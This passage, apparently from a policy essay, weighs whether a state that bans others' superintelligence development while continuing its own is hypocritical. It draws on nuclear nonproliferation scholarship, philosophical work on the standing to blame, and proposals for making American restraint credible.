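The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists disarmament language that had also disappeared by the fourth draft, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle the five nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five's refusal to discuss disarmament seriously. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers afterwards that they were wrong to assume others would keep their obligations if the five ignored theirs, and stressed that the treaty's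 obligations remain in force. The NPT has survived accusations of hypocrisy for half a century, but its members find it increasingly hard to agree on anything new.

### Standing to blame and permission to prevent

Philosophers discuss hypocrisy in terms of standing, meaning a person's entitlement to blame someone else. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen discussed an Israeli ambassador's statement that no grievance could justify deliberately killing innocent people. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to say this to Palestinians, even if it was true.

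Cohen thought that people can challenge a critic's standing in two ways. They can reply that the critic has done something as bad or worse, or that he shares responsibility for the act he condemns because, for instance, he provoked it or left them no alternative. The second reply is hard for the United States to answer. Its companies led the race to build superintelligence, and its officials told the world that the winner would dominate everyone else, which helped give its rivals a reason to join the race.

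R. Jay Wallace argues in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that anyone who blames another person takes on a commitment to examine his own conduct by the same standard. The hypocrite refuses to do this, and so protects himself from blame while exposing others to it, as though his interests mattered more than theirs. On this account, a hypocrite can correct the fault, so an American president who said "we have been endangering you too, and we are stopping" could criticise another country's project without hypocrisy.

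In *The Standing to Blame* (2013), Macalester Bell argues that hypocrites don't lose the standing to blame others, because their criticism can still be accurate and can still make a wrongdoer notice what he has done. If she is right, the government in the opening case has to answer the coalition's warning even if the coalition has broken its own rule.

Even if Cohen and Wallace are right, their arguments concern blame, and the enforcers can reply that blame is not their main aim. A man who once committed a murder may still grab the arm of someone about to push a stranger under a train, and the attacker can hardly object that the man has no standing to stop him. If superintelligence would kill everyone, the coalition's record seems just as irrelevant to whether it may stop the training run.

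This is a good reply, but the murder in the example is in the past. An enforcer that keeps building superintelligence is more like a gunman firing into a crowd who shoots a second gunman. He may save lives by doing it, but he could save as many by putting down his own gun. Suppose two projects each carry an independent 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, for a combined chance of 19 percent. The enforcer could cut this to 10 percent by bombing its rival's project, but it could achieve the same reduction by closing its own, without killing anyone in an air strike.

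An enforcer that calls force a last resort has to explain why it did not first stop its own AI development, the one measure entirely under its control. It can answer that if it stopped, the rival would be alone in the race and half the danger would remain. That is a reason to offer to stop together, which would remove all of the danger, but it doesn't justify bombing the rival and then continuing to develop AI itself.

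The reply also does not answer several complaints. Outsiders still have reason to doubt the motive of an enforcer that exempts itself, and therefore its evidence. The burden can be unfair even when the demand is right. During a drought a man should save water, but he has a fair grievance if the neighbour who reports him is filling a swimming pool. Governments that feel cheated may also cooperate less, which could make the ban fail.

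### Whether restraint by the strong wins cooperation

In the main study of that last possibility, *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) examined the claim that progress on disarmament by the nuclear powers leads other states to support nonproliferation. He set out the arguments for and against the claim, without testing them statistically, and asked what would have to be true about states' security, bargaining within the treaty, moral norms, domestic politics and human psychology for each argument to work.

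Knopf separates direct effects, in which the nuclear powers' behaviour leads another country to build a bomb, from indirect ones, in which it makes other countries unwilling to help enforce the rules. He thinks neither those who believe in these effects nor those who doubt them are right in every case. For example, sceptics say countries arm against regional rivals and ignore the superpowers, but India's regional rival was China, one of the five recognised nuclear powers. He concludes that some effect probably exists and varies from case to case.

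Knopf considers fairness the strongest reason to expect an effect. In his summary for the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he argues that people who feel someone has broken a bargain may refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. Laboratory experiments support this. When one person proposes how to split some money and a second can accept or leave both with nothing, the second often rejects a very small share. But these experiments tested individuals, not governments, and Knopf expects only a modest effect. He also notes that large cuts could alarm allies that rely on American nuclear protection and push them towards getting their own nuclear weapons.

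Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the claim statistically. He compared the size of the American arsenal in each year from 1945 to 2011 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states supplied others with sensitive nuclear technology, and how states voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no relationship between the size of the arsenal and any of these behaviours, and the result held when he measured American nuclear weapons in other ways. He attributes states' decisions to other security, economic and political factors.

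That is evidence against a simple version of the claim. A government that badly wants a bomb apparently doesn't base its decision on how many warheads the United States has. But the test is limited because the arsenal has only one size in any year, so the test has only 67 slowly changing figures with which to explain the behaviour of the whole world. Those figures also changed alongside much else, including the end of the Cold War. The United States never came close to disarming, so the data cannot show what would have happened if it had.

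Kroenig may also have measured the wrong thing. Knopf had already argued that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the five intend to keep them forever. *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017) objects that Kroenig's study leaves out where the United States deploys its conventional forces, which other countries are more likely to face, and therefore to fear, than its nuclear weapons. If so, nuclear cuts might not reassure a government that expects an invasion, and a halt to superintelligence development might likewise not reassure one that fears the AI weapons America already has.

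Sceptics also note that the proliferation problem grew worse over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals shrank rapidly (New Paradigms Forum, *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation*). But a few determined governments, such as North Korea's, accounted for most of the problem. Scheinman (2021) points out that the number of nuclear-armed states had not risen in thirty years, because South Africa left the group and North Korea joined it. With so few cases, one country's decision can change the apparent trend.

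A bipartisan commission that advised the US Congress in 2009, quoted by Reif, doubted that American nuclear cuts would influence North Korea or Iran. But it thought other countries might not support nonproliferation if the nuclear powers took no further steps toward disarmament. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy, for example, said the country would accept no additional restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarming, and Brazil has not signed the agreement that would give inspectors wider access. Fairness may not be its only reason, since it also has commercial secrets to protect in its enrichment plant.

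The distinction fits AI well. An enforcer's own restraint probably won't dissuade the government most determined to build superintelligence, but a ban would also depend on customs officers in Malaysia, factories in Taiwan and inspectors' access to sites in Brazil. Kroenig's test barely covers this kind of cooperation, and the case for expecting restraint to affect it rests mainly on Knopf's reasoning and a few examples such as Brazil's. An enforcer would be unwise to rely on its example to win cooperation, and more unwise to assume that it could exempt itself without losing any.

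### The charges against an AI ban

A selective ban is a double standard by definition. It also invites charges of favouritism, self-interest and breaking a bargain. Washington's abandoned plan for rationing chips favoured its allies, and no American strategist has proposed bombing a laboratory in London. The enforcer's motive looks doubtful once its president has told the United Nations that he means to stay ahead. An enforcer can't break a bargain it hasn't made, but it would probably have to offer one, such as a promise to share the benefits later or to negotiate limits once its lead was secure. That promise would closely resemble Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the stronger party would decide when to keep it.

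A general ban avoids this problem if everyone stops at the same time. In MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China accept the limits on training from the start, whereas the NPT's nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. Scher and colleagues admit that America would lose its technological lead under the plan. That sacrifice gives other countries more reason to believe the danger is real, since a government seldom gives up a lead because of a danger it has invented. They would have much less reason to believe it if a transition period let the founding countries finish the models they were already training.

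But the United States and China would keep their head start if models trained before the ban remained in use, so the starting date might matter as much as 1 January 1967 does in the NPT. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models of the permitted size more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, which would narrow the gap, but the research restrictions they propose would then slow that progress. The founders could make amends by letting every member use the best older models through supervised data centres, without handing over copies. If the founders considered those models too dangerous to share even this way, they would have to justify keeping them.

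Exempting military sites would bring the double standard back into a supposedly general ban. A model trained in a secret air force laboratory is no easier to control than one trained by a company, and outsiders would be less able to find out about it. The NPT has a similar gap, because the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes don't have to open their weapons plants to inspectors. A ban on superintelligence could still let armies use AI in many ways, but their training runs would have to obey the same limits and undergo the same checks as everyone else's.

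Favouritism would be the hardest charge to avoid. If Israel or South Korea exceeded the training limit, Washington would be tempted to negotiate an exception, and it could probably find respectable reasons, as it did for India in 2008. Beijing would be tempted to do the same for a friend. An agreement could require the wider membership to approve any exception, on terms other countries could also meet. Pakistan would then at least know what it had to do to qualify, though the great powers still wouldn't be impartial.

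### Making American restraint believable

Even if the United States keeps building AI, it can promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest examine this restraint and recommend it mainly for America's own sake, because it could make a rival less likely to start a preventive war. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

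They describe two ways to make the promise believable. The first is costly signals, which reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives because they carry a loss or the risk of one. A president might "tie his hands" by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking his word would damage America's reputation. But the penalty has to be larger than anything even an aggressive government could gain by breaking the promise. Otherwise such a government could make the same promise, wait until it had an advantage, and break it.

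The second is what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for America to destroy its rivals' independence. These do not depend on who is president or how much he values his reputation, but they are much harder to arrange. Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include escrow mechanisms, "active shields" and automatic degradation, and they say such measures may depend on technology that does not yet exist.

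Measures that need no major breakthrough include diplomacy, rules on personnel and war powers, and writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how an AI model should behave. A published specification would help because foreign governments could read it and test whether public models followed it. But a later administration could rewrite it, and a foreign government could not easily check which model the Pentagon was using. The promise to respect sovereignty would also have to cover companies, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power when its AlphaGo mastered the game of Go.

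A rival that already doubts America's ability or wish to dominate it may need only a little reassurance to decide against war. America's promise of restraint may also have to hold only until the rival catches up.

A believable promise not to dominate others would help most with the charge of false motive, because the enforcer could more plausibly say it was acting for safety. The double standard would remain, since America would still be building what it forbade others to build, and the promise would not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI.
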